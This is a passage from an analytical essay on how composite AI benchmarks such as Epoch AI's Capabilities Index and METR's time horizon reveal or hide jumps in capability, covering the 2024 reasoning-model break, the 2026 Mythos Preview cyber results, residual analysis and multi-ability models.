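But a correlation of 0.97 does not show that the intervals are right. Evenly spaced numbers starting at zero also have a correlation of about 0.97 with their own squares, although the gaps between the squares keep growing. Rank is also a poor measure of progress, because if a company divided one improvement into 100 small releases, the frontier would climb 100 places instead of one. Lewis thinks the ECI has a milder version of this problem, because its intervals depend partly on which benchmarks people have written.

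Averaging over more benchmarks reduces such distortions only if the distortions differ from test to test. Suppose 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions require reading a chart. A model that learns to read charts can gain 30 points, while a model that becomes much better at reasoning may solve only five more hard questions. If other benchmarks gave too much weight to other skills, the errors would partly cancel. But benchmark writers tend to look for tasks that separate the current leading models, so many tests may exaggerate gains in the same part of the scale.

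The ECI's intervals can be far from people's impressions of progress. In a fit that included older data, Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1 unit from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though many people had found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that sparse data make the early estimates unreliable. Lewis says the intervals come from the model's assumptions, so there was no reason to expect them to match how impressed people were.

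His objection is strongest against claims about the exact pace of progress. It barely weakens the claim that newer leading models are more capable than older ones. It also doesn't apply to pauses, because a frontier that gains nothing for two months is flat on any scale that ranks the models in the same order.

### The time horizon as a transformed score

The choice of unit matters most when people compare the ECI with the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The ECI frontier rises in a roughly straight line, whereas time horizons have grown exponentially.

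Both measures use the same kind of curve. If a task takes people time t and a model has time horizon h, METR's formula for the chance of success has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ln h − ln t)))

METR uses the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the human time in place of difficulty. It times people or estimates how long they take, so it doesn't have to infer difficulty from AI models' scores. It also fits the slope a to each model instead of each benchmark.

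Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predict time horizons fairly well. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with METR results, and tested it on the rest. It accounted for 85% of the variation and gives this conversion, with the result in minutes:

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

A gain of 0.19 units doubles the time horizon. That is about 4.5 ECI points, close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI observed when it launched the index. With 5 points per doubling, the same progress looks like this in the two units:

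| ECI | Time horizon, as a multiple of its value at ECI 130 |
|---|---|
| 130 | 1 |
| 140 | 4 |
| 150 | 16 |
| 160 | 64 |

The ECI rises by 10 points in every row, while the time horizon rises by 3, 12 and 48. The two charts are consistent because the same progress is steady when measured in ECI points and accelerating when measured by time horizon.

Whether a trend counts as smooth can also depend on the unit. If the time horizon doubles every quarter for seven quarters, all seven gains are equal on the ECI's scale. But in minutes, the last gain is 3.5 times the average, which counts as a jump if the threshold is twice the average.

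Lewis doubts that minutes are the better unit for capability. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis also finds that the logarithm of the time horizon closely follows the percentage of METR's tasks that a model completes, with each doubling adding about 6 percentage points, so the time horizon is roughly a benchmark score on an exponential scale.

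He suggests that the stretching occurs because the time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder. A steady gain in ability would then bring exponentially longer tasks within a model's reach. But minutes have a practical meaning that ECI points lack, since employers pay for time. The exponential curve may therefore be more useful for estimating how much human work a model could take over, even if the straight line better reflects how much the model has improved.

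## Whether a composite shows a break when one occurs

The ECI can show a change in the pace of progress because the fit ignores release dates. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly and reliably it would do so by running their method on artificial data in which they knew when progress had sped up.

### Tests on artificial data

The researchers simulated capability as a line that rises steadily and then, at a chosen date such as the start of 2027, becomes 2, 4 or 8 times as steep. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original rate. A typical simulation had 600 models and 30 benchmarks spread over a decade. They simulated each model's scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%.

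They then estimated every capability from the scores alone, picked out the record-setting models, and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. The fit also estimated the date of the bend. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

With moderate random noise and all models speeding up, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise affected the delay most. An eightfold increase in noise, from 0.5 to 4 times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

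Noise strongly affects how soon a break becomes visible. The frontier usually gains 0.55 units a year, so doubling that rate adds 0.046 units a month. In the researchers' example settings, a model's capability varies randomly by about 0.05 units. The extra gain is no larger than this variation after one month, but nearly three times as large after three. With four times the noise, the extra gain takes more than four months to equal the variation.

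In some simulations, only a quarter of the models sped up (the paper's appendix gives a tenth). Detection was 27% faster when all the models sped up. The difference is probably small because the method tracks only the frontier, which soon consists of the faster models.

Each simulated model has one capability that determines its scores on every benchmark, so the tests cover a change of pace that all benchmarks share, not a jump in one skill. A simulation in which a quarter of the models speed up is like a few companies pulling ahead of the rest. The tests also don't cover a sudden jump in level, because the simulated line bends without a gap. Ho and colleagues add that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single bend.

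The method also raises many false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose 20 of 100 periods contain a real acceleration and the method catches all of them. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so about 40% of its alarms would be right. That share would be 64% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 32% at the highest. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

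### The break in 2024

Ho and colleagues applied the method to real scores and found a bend in April 2024. The frontier's rate of improvement rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just under the factor of two they had set for detection, so the method would not have flagged the change.

Epoch AI found nearly the same bend in a separate analysis of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set records. The rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. These favoured the bent line by factors of 13.5 and 5.7. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the 90% range was 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

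The date is puzzling because the whole range falls before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. One possible reason is that both analyses required the two lines to meet. A later Epoch AI analysis fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and these do not meet. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the other is at 132.6, a gap of 4.7 points. The reasoning line also rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so if we extend both lines backwards, they cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A method that requires the lines to meet would therefore show a September jump as a bend some months earlier.

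The frontier also jumped by the rule used earlier, which counts a three-month gain of more than twice the average as a jump. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to June 2024, the frontier rose by only 2.6 points. In the three months to 12 September 2024 it rose by 7.8, mostly on the last day, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. The average quarterly gain from March 2023 to June 2026 was 2.8 points. The September gain was 2.8 times the average, and the 6.0-point gain in the quarter that included o1 was 2.2 times the average.

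The slow start lowers the average, which inflates both ratios. Against the later average of 3.7 points, the September quarter is still slightly over the limit, but the o1 quarter is not. The estimates for individual models are uncertain by several points, so the exact ratios matter less than the fact that the two largest gains came with the first reasoning models. The composite was smooth after September 2024, but not over the whole period since GPT-4.

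### Four measures of the same period

In April 2026 Epoch AI checked whether other measures had accelerated too. Besides the ECI, it used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from individual mathematics questions, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line. Another allowed one bend, and a third used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The other five curved upwards by different amounts, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

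A flexible curve can follow past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's forecast errors over the following six months. It then added the next model and repeated the process. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways it prepared the data, one of which fills in values between releases so that a rush of new models does not look like faster progress.

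The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across the three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But on each measure, several of the upward curves gave forecasts that were about as good, so the study's results don't show whether the pace changed once or is still increasing.

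It also could not isolate the cause, because around the same time developers began to use more computation when a model answers, train more by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for successful attempts), and have models write out their reasoning. The label "reasoning model" covers all of these changes.

The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, and a single straight line forecast it best. WeirdML gives a model no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. The data also covered only about a year before the reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

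The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

### Whether the benchmarks caused the break

Critics of the ECI have proposed that benchmarks, as well as models, changed in 2024. Many new benchmarks appeared that year, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models more sharply than older benchmarks do. In the ECI's fit, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes that are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the fit's penalty on extreme values.

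Steeper benchmarks create a false acceleration only if the fit misestimates their slopes. For example, if the new slopes are twice the old ones but the fit treats them as 1.5 times, it would overstate gains on the new benchmarks by a third. The measured speed-up was about 90%, so correcting for this error would still leave a real speed-up of roughly 40%.

The rest of the proposed explanation concerns what the benchmarks test. If more of them require multi-step reasoning, the index gives more weight to the skill that reasoning models are best at. Those models then get higher capability scores even if their other skills have improved no faster than before.

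A similar problem may affect METR's time horizon, which researchers have cited as independent support for the 2024 acceleration. METR's suite combines a set of very short software actions, roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, with a set of much longer ones. Scores began to rise faster at about the point where the leading models moved from the short set to the long one. If a longer task is a chain of short actions, the long set may separate models more sharply.

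One odd result from METR supports this. If we count every short task that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a success, its time horizon falls by about 25%, although a better record should not lower it. This happens because a single curve has to fit both the short and the long tasks. With no failures on the short tasks, the best-fitting curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

Chaining has a limited effect, however. With logistic curves, a long chain's rise is only about 30% narrower than a single action's, so a steady trend would look at most about 1.4 times as fast on the long tasks. Epoch AI estimated that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024, which chaining alone could explain. But Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, a 75% speed-up, and chaining would explain only about half of that.

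Changes in the benchmarks are a less likely explanation for gaps between models released at about the same time. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, less than a month later. They score 133.1 and 139.7 in Epoch AI's table. That 6.6-point gap equals about a year of progress at the non-reasoning rate, and no change in the benchmarks between the two releases could account for it. The choice of benchmarks could still exaggerate the gap, since R1 would score lower on a collection with fewer reasoning tests. The jump in level therefore seems better supported than the steeper trend that followed.

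The WeirdML result fits both accounts. Developers had not trained models for its conditions, and it is also a single benchmark with a shallow slope. Deciding between the accounts requires tests on which they predict different results:

| Tests given to models from before and after 2024 | If reasoning training sped up progress | If steeper benchmarks created the bend |
|---|---|---|
| One wide-range set in mathematics or programming | Faster progress | No change |
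| Wide-range tests followed by narrow ones, in a field developers have not targeted | No change | Apparent speed-up |
| WeirdML | No change | No change |

The test in the first row would be the more useful one because it keeps the benchmarks fixed. It needs tasks that range from easy enough for GPT-4 to hard enough for the models of 2026, and few existing benchmarks cover that range. Two easier checks are to refit the ECI either without the penalty on slopes or with the share of reasoning tests held constant over time. If the bend shrank a great deal in either case, that would support the artefact explanation.

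### A possible break in 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. Anthropic measured the leap with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which includes internal benchmarks and is not comparable with the public one. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of that part of the card, Anthropic splits its trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after the split by the slope before it.

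The measured increase in the rate of progress depends heavily on where the trend is split. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, with the split at Claude Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Other splits give ratios of up to 4.3, according to *Overview*, a summary of the whole system card.

Opus 4.5 came out only about four and a half months before the Mythos results were published. Over that time, the difference between 15.5 and 28.8 points a year comes to about 5 points. If Mythos gained all 5 at once, splitting the trend two months before it would give a slope ratio of nearly 3. The same 5 points spread over two years would raise the rate by only 2.5 points a year, a ratio of about 1.2. Because the period after the split is so short, the slope ratio does not show whether the gain was a one-off jump or a lasting acceleration.

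Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos results, was about 1 point above the trend Anthropic had fitted through Opus 4.6, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. This suggests that the jump was a one-off, but it does not rule out a faster pace at the frontier, because Opus 4.7 belongs to a different line of models. The size of the jump is also uncertain because most benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by human researchers, not to AI speeding up its own development.

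The public ECI did not show the jump in April because Epoch AI's table, as of September 2026, contains no score for Mythos Preview. In November, METR published an assessment that put progress at Anthropic at about double its earlier pace, according to the website Globaia. METR also used Anthropic's version of the index and got a higher figure than Anthropic had, mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

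### How people shape the trend

The people who write, choose and retire benchmarks influence how smooth a composite looks. Ho and colleagues explain that Epoch AI prioritizes unsaturated benchmarks in its collection, which changes often. In July 2026, Bogaart and colleagues announced 13 additions, seven of which are used in the ECI, a month after nine other additions.

This turnover could hide a real slowdown. If models began to improve more slowly while new benchmarks covered narrower and narrower ranges of capability, scores on each new benchmark would still climb quickly. The ECI's fit can correct for this only if its assumption about the shape of the curves holds. Turnover could also hide an acceleration, if benchmark writers responded with much harder tests that covered wider ranges.

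Researchers may also make progress look smoother by no longer improving a system once it has beaten the record. Many later neural networks would perform much worse without batch normalisation, a technique that makes networks easier to train. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, only from 4.94% to 4.82%. The researchers had little reason to keep tuning their system after taking the record, so some of the technique's benefit probably appeared in later papers.

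Researchers don't always stop when they narrowly beat a record. ResNet, a design that made much deeper networks practical to train, seems to have beaten the previous ImageNet record by a wide margin because doing so was easy. An AI company that earns money from a large lead also has less reason to stop at a narrow one than a researcher who only needs a new record to publish a paper. Smooth progress on an academic benchmark is therefore weak evidence that commercial progress will be smooth.

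A plain average can also change when its publisher replaces old benchmarks, even if the model stays the same. If a model averages 60% on ten benchmarks, and the publisher replaces two on which it scores 95% with two on which it scores 10%, its average falls to 43%. For this reason, values from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average, are not comparable.

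The publisher could add 17 points to every value in the new version so that the two series meet. That removes the drop, but the pace can still change where they meet. The two retired benchmarks could have added at most 1 more point to the model's average, whereas their replacements can add up to 18. The same improvement in models would therefore raise the average faster after the switch, which a reader might mistake for faster progress.

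The ECI's joint fit avoids such joins, but its past values change. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by 4.0 points in Epoch AI's earlier table and by 3.1 in the September 2026 table. Later test results can therefore change the size of a break long after the models came out.

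## Jumps in particular skills that a composite dilutes

In an equally weighted average of 50 benchmarks, the rise in the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score from 5% to 97.6% adds less than 2 points. A stalled skill is just as hard to see, because if 49 benchmarks gain 10 points each and the fiftieth gains nothing, the average still gains 9.8 points.

Unequal weights can change this arithmetic, but only for skills that the composite tests. Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, the Cyber ECI, includes some benchmarks that the general ECI leaves out. A jump on the omitted benchmarks shows up in the general index only if the model also improves at related skills, such as programming.

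### Cybersecurity in 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with a time horizon like METR's. It gives models self-contained tasks that involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in a test system. To measure the length of each task, it times experts or asks them to estimate how long they would take. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

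In November 2025 AISI estimated that this 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was a doubling every 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above both trend lines.

The safety research firm Lyptus Research also found that growth had sped up. In its study, which involved ten security professionals, the horizon doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

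AISI has also built a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize actions that would set off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could attack a well-defended system.

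Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks using a modified version of the ECI's method. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The evidence on finding new flaws is weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending. On curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos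 Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A cyber index can therefore hide differences between skills, just as a general index does.

### The same model on general indices

In May 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, judged Mythos Preview "not actually far off trend" on the ECI, a general index. He thought its gains were concentrated in areas such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

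Marcus relied on a graph by the writer Ramez Naam. Todd noted in his newsletter that Epoch AI had published no score for the model, though outsiders believed it was on trend.

On Anthropic's own version of the index, the model's 5.8-point lead over the trend equals about four and a half months of progress at the earlier pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* took the company's figures as a sign that Anthropic had made about half a year of progress in two months.

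Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The company published the results only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off it.

Claude Fable 5, a related model, provides an indirect check. It came out in June 2026 and ranked first on the public index with a score of 161, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, the news site ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI later revised the score to 162.5, almost exactly on its trend line, which passes through about 162 in mid-June. If Mythos Preview had been equally capable in April, it would have been about 3 points above the line, or two and a half months ahead.

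These estimates put the model's general lead between zero and about 4.5 months, compared with 7 months in cybersecurity. The cybersecurity lead was probably larger, but its interval starts at 3 months, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### How much the tests contributed to the jump

AISI's suite of cyber tasks is a narrow test, and the newest models had nearly reached its ceiling. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time, and it also completed the sixth every time when AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

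When a model's success rate on the longest tasks is close to 100%, small changes in that rate have a large effect on its estimated horizon. With METR's curve and a slope of 1, raising the rate from 95% to 99% multiplies the estimated horizon by 5.2. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that is about 11 months of apparent progress, but the difference between the two rates is barely detectable with six tasks. AISI therefore gives both models very wide upper error bars.

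AISI's text limit also affects the size of the jump. It keeps models comparable over time and makes their horizons measurable, but it leads to underestimates of what they can do. Recent models benefit most from higher limits, so testing with a higher limit might show a bigger gap between old and new models.

In the network simulation, the gain depends on the scoring rule. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the total, up from 50% for Opus 4.6. If only complete attacks count, the score rises from 0% to 30%. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished 3. With ten attempts each, luck alone could produce a gap that large.

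The later version also completed AISI's second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a chart with one point per named model would omit the improvement or show it at the wrong date. Some early comparisons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used a weaker internal version, which helps explain why some people saw little difference between the two.

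*How good is Mythos?* found evidence compatible with progress being exactly on trend or several months ahead. AISI reported that its pre-Mythos estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months no matter which single model it left out, but said it was too early to tell whether the newest models marked an isolated break or a faster trend.

Epoch AI's cyber index is better evidence for a real jump than AISI's suite alone, because it includes newer benchmarks that the models had not saturated and its interval excludes a lead of zero. Still, much of the lead came from four sets of tests. Two of them, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both ask a model to turn known flaws into working attacks, but they can show different amounts of progress for the same pair of models. When OpenAI later compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the score rose from 78.5% to 100% on ExploitBench, but only from 30.3% to 42.4% on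 ExploitGym. Many of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible. If 65% are solvable, as Epoch AI assumes, Astra's score is about 65% of the highest possible score.

Anthropic released the next model in the series, Mythos 5, in June 2026, and it was only modestly better on cyber tests. That fits a one-off gain better than permanently faster progress, though two months is a short time to judge from.

### Skills that lag behind the composite

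A model can also be worse at a skill than its composite score suggests. One possible example comes from EBR-bench, which Bogaart and colleagues introduced in July 2026. It uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems get better at a hard task by attempting it repeatedly, and early results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration when other measures did, may be another example.

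Marcus expected a similar gap in paid work. He guessed that Mythos Preview would score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online work tasks an AI system can complete. This kind of work matters most to forecasts about jobs.

Some lags are specific to one developer. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared the general ECI of Anthropic's models with indices built only from programming or mathematics benchmarks. Most generations of Claude scored higher on the programming index than on the general one, and earlier generations scored clearly lower on the mathematics index. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within 1 point of the general score, so that gap may be closing.

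Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains how to compare such scores. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 performs on mathematics benchmarks as well as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. Comparing the two scores therefore shows which models are unusually good or bad at mathematics for their general level.

Epoch AI rescales every domain to match the general index, so the domain scores cannot show whether mathematics as a whole is ahead or behind. Suppose models gained 28 points a year in mathematics and 14 overall, measured in the same unit. Rescaling would halve the mathematics gains, and the two trends would look the same. A lag that all models share will show up only against an outside standard, such as human performance or how long a task takes people.

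### Residuals

The simplest way to find what a composite leaves out is to compare a model's actual score on each benchmark with the score its composite value predicts. The difference, called the residual, accounts for the benchmark's difficulty, which raw scores do not. In a table published by Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 and scores 78% on a set of competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath. A model at that general level might be expected to do much worse on the harder test, so the gap doesn't mean the model is bad at FrontierMath.

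Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at any ECI value, so readers can calculate residuals themselves. Ho and colleagues did this and found that Claude models scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench. A pattern that recurs across a developer's models is more informative than one large residual, because the ECI's predictions are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

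The same residual can represent different amounts of capability on different benchmarks. If a model is expected to score 50% but gets 60%, it has performed like a model with an ECI about 5 points higher if the benchmark is WeirdML, but only about 2 points higher if it is ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI has a much steeper curve. Dividing the difference in log-odds between the actual and expected scores by the benchmark's slope puts residuals in comparable units.

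A model's unusual scores also affect the composite used to predict them. Suppose a model performs at a level of 150 on nine benchmarks and 170 on a tenth. If all ten count equally, its composite is 152. Compared with that composite, the model seems 2 points weak on the nine ordinary benchmarks and only 18 points ahead on the tenth, instead of 20. Predicting a skill's benchmark scores from a composite that excludes them avoids this distortion.

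A separate jump in one skill shows up as a change in the residual from one model to the next. A large residual doesn't necessarily mean that the skill has jumped, since a new Claude model may have the family's usual advantage in programming.

### Measuring more than one ability

If residuals follow a pattern, adding another number for each model can capture it. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI used this approach to divide benchmark scores into two components, giving each model a number for general capability and another for what he called "Claudiness", after the models it distinguishes. His result suggests that many of the differences between models with similar general ability are systematic rather than random. But a component describes a profile of strengths and weaknesses, and finding out when that profile changed requires dated scores.

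A more detailed version of the ECI has four axes. It gives each model four abilities and each benchmark four weights, called loadings, which set how much each ability counts. The expected score is:

score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + λ₃θ₃ + λ₄θ₄ − d)))

Here g is the score from guessing, the θs are the model's abilities, the λs are the benchmark's loadings on those abilities, and d is the benchmark's difficulty. A sudden gain in one ability raises scores mainly on benchmarks with a high loading on it. Because the formula adds the abilities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This may not be true of tasks that require several skills at once.

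The analysis includes scores from people as well as AI models. Its axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-answering tests. In the main result, leading models in the summer of 2026 are ahead of every human group on the science axis but behind human experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single number cannot show.

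However, only 6% of the possible scores exist, so the results depend on extra assumptions. One is that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last, and to improve more when more time has passed between them. The data can outweigh this assumption, but when a model has few scores, the assumption pulls its estimated abilities towards steady progress, which makes jumps harder to detect. Four of the ten runs also placed the human groups differently, which shifted by years some forecasts of when AI would overtake those groups.

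The ADeLe test battery defines abilities in advance instead of deriving them from patterns in the scores. Its 18 dimensions include spatial reasoning, attention, and knowledge of particular fields. A language model rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each dimension, from level 0 to level 5 or above. A test-taker's ability on a dimension is roughly the level at which it correctly answers half the questions that are no more demanding on any other dimension.

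These scores don't change when someone adds another model to the comparison, and each level has a description in words. ADeLe's results show that many benchmarks don't measure exactly what they are meant to, because they require unrelated abilities or leave out relevant ones. They also show that knowledge depends mostly on model size, while training models to work through problems at length improves their reasoning.

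Across 21 language models, progress on nearly all groups of dimensions looks close to linear over time. This is some evidence against large hidden jumps in the abilities that ADeLe covers. It has little bearing on the cyber case, because the questions are text-only and models answer them without outside tools. Also, none of the 21 is a Claude model, and no question is rated above level 5.

### Question-level data

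A single benchmark's score can also hide a jump. Suppose a mathematics test contains 80 algebra questions and 20 geometry questions, and a model that used to fail all the geometry questions now gets them all right. Its total rises by 20 points, as it could if the model had made smaller improvements in both subjects. Results on individual questions would distinguish the two cases.

The WILD dataset, introduced by Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, records whether each of 65 models correctly answered each of 109,564 questions, drawn from 163 tasks in 27 benchmarks. One factor explains almost 70% of the variation in these results, and two more each explain more than would be expected from random data.

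Their statistical model gives every AI model a general ability plus a few narrower ones. It predicts the chance of a correct answer with this formula:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(G + θ·K − δ)))

G is general ability, θ·K is the sum of the narrower abilities, each multiplied by the question's loading on it, δ is the question's difficulty, and α is its slope. To place a new model, the method chooses questions one at a time, picking the most informative one given the model's earlier answers.

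After 16 questions, Krumdick and colleagues could predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error fell below 6, and the version with several abilities beat the version with one on every task, by a particularly large margin on a set of mathematics problems.

An average error of 7 points can hide a much larger error on one task. If the method missed by 6 points on 111 tasks and by 90 on the last, the average would be 6.8. The data are also weak evidence about sudden gains at the frontier, because most of the tasks are short with definite answers and the main analysis excludes reasoning models, though a small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no clear loss of accuracy.

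The 70% figure also depends on which models are in the data. WILD includes both very small models and large commercial ones, so their general ability must vary widely. Suppose the standard deviation of general ability is 10 points across all models but only 3 among the current leaders, while that of specific skills is 6.5 in both groups. General ability would then account for 70% of the variation across all models but only 18% among the leaders. A composite can therefore separate old models from new ones well and still miss most of the differences between two leading models released in the same month.

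### A worked check for a new model

Suppose a new model has an index value of 160, estimated from other benchmarks, and we then look at its scores on seven more. The numbers below are invented, and every benchmark has a slope of 0.1. The last column gives the index value at which we would expect a model to get the actual score.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Predicted score | Actual score | Residual | Implied level |
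|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics 1 | 160 | 50% | 52% | +2 | 161 |
| Mathematics 2 | 150 | 73% | 70% | −3 | 158 |
| Programming | 155 | 62% | 60% | −2 | 159 |
| Science | 140 | 88% | 86% | −2 | 158 |
| Cybersecurity 1 | 165 | 38% | 62% | +24 | 170 |
| Cybersecurity 2 | 170 | 27% | 50% | +23 | 170 |
| Learning from experience | 165 | 38% | 15% | −23 | 148 |

Each residual is the actual score minus the score that the logistic curve predicts from the index. The typical error is 10 points, so only residuals beyond about 20 points are worth listing, which leaves three. But if the errors followed a bell curve, about one residual in twenty would be that large by chance, so a model with 40 scores would have about two.

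The next step is to check whether the large residuals involve the same skill. Both cybersecurity tests imply a level of 170, which makes a real strength more likely, especially if different people wrote the tests and ran them under different conditions. Only one test measures learning from experience, so the low score could reflect a peculiarity of that test or its harness. A second test of the same skill would help show whether the weakness is real.

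The next step is to compare the result with the developer's earlier models. If the previous model was already 6 points better at cybersecurity than its general level implied, then 6 of the new model's 10 extra points are a strength the developer's models already had, and only 4 are new.

The last step is to compare the model with the trend in that skill. If the cyber trend stands at 163 on the release date and rises by 14 points a year, a model at 170 is half a year ahead. When the next leading models come out, readers can check whether they keep pulling away from the old trend line or move back towards it.

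## Whether smoothness is evidence of one gradually growing ability

At least two accounts can explain a smooth composite. In the one-ability account, a general ability grows gradually from one model release to the next, and each benchmark covers a narrow range of that ability. In the separate-skills account, models acquire many unrelated skills abruptly at different times, and each benchmark tests one of them.

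Suppose two developers both release a model on each of six dates, and every model scores either 0% or 100% on each of five benchmarks, A to E. The table lists the benchmarks each developer's latest model has solved.

| Date | First developer | Second developer, one ability | Second developer, separate skills | Average score for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | 0% |
| 2 | A | A | C | 20% |
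| 3 | A, B | A, B | A, C | 40% |
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, C, E | 60% |
| 5 | A, B, C, D | A, B, C, D | A, C, D, E | 80% |
| 6 | all | all | all | 100% |

The average rises by 20 points at every date in all three columns, so it cannot show which account is right. The first developer's individual scores can't either, because the order A to E could come from one growing ability or from five unrelated skills that happened to arrive in that order. The accounts differ only in what they predict for the second developer. Its models would solve the benchmarks in the same order if there were one ability, but could solve them in any order if the skills were separate. In the table's separate-skills case, the two developers' orders have a rank correlation of only 0.1 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

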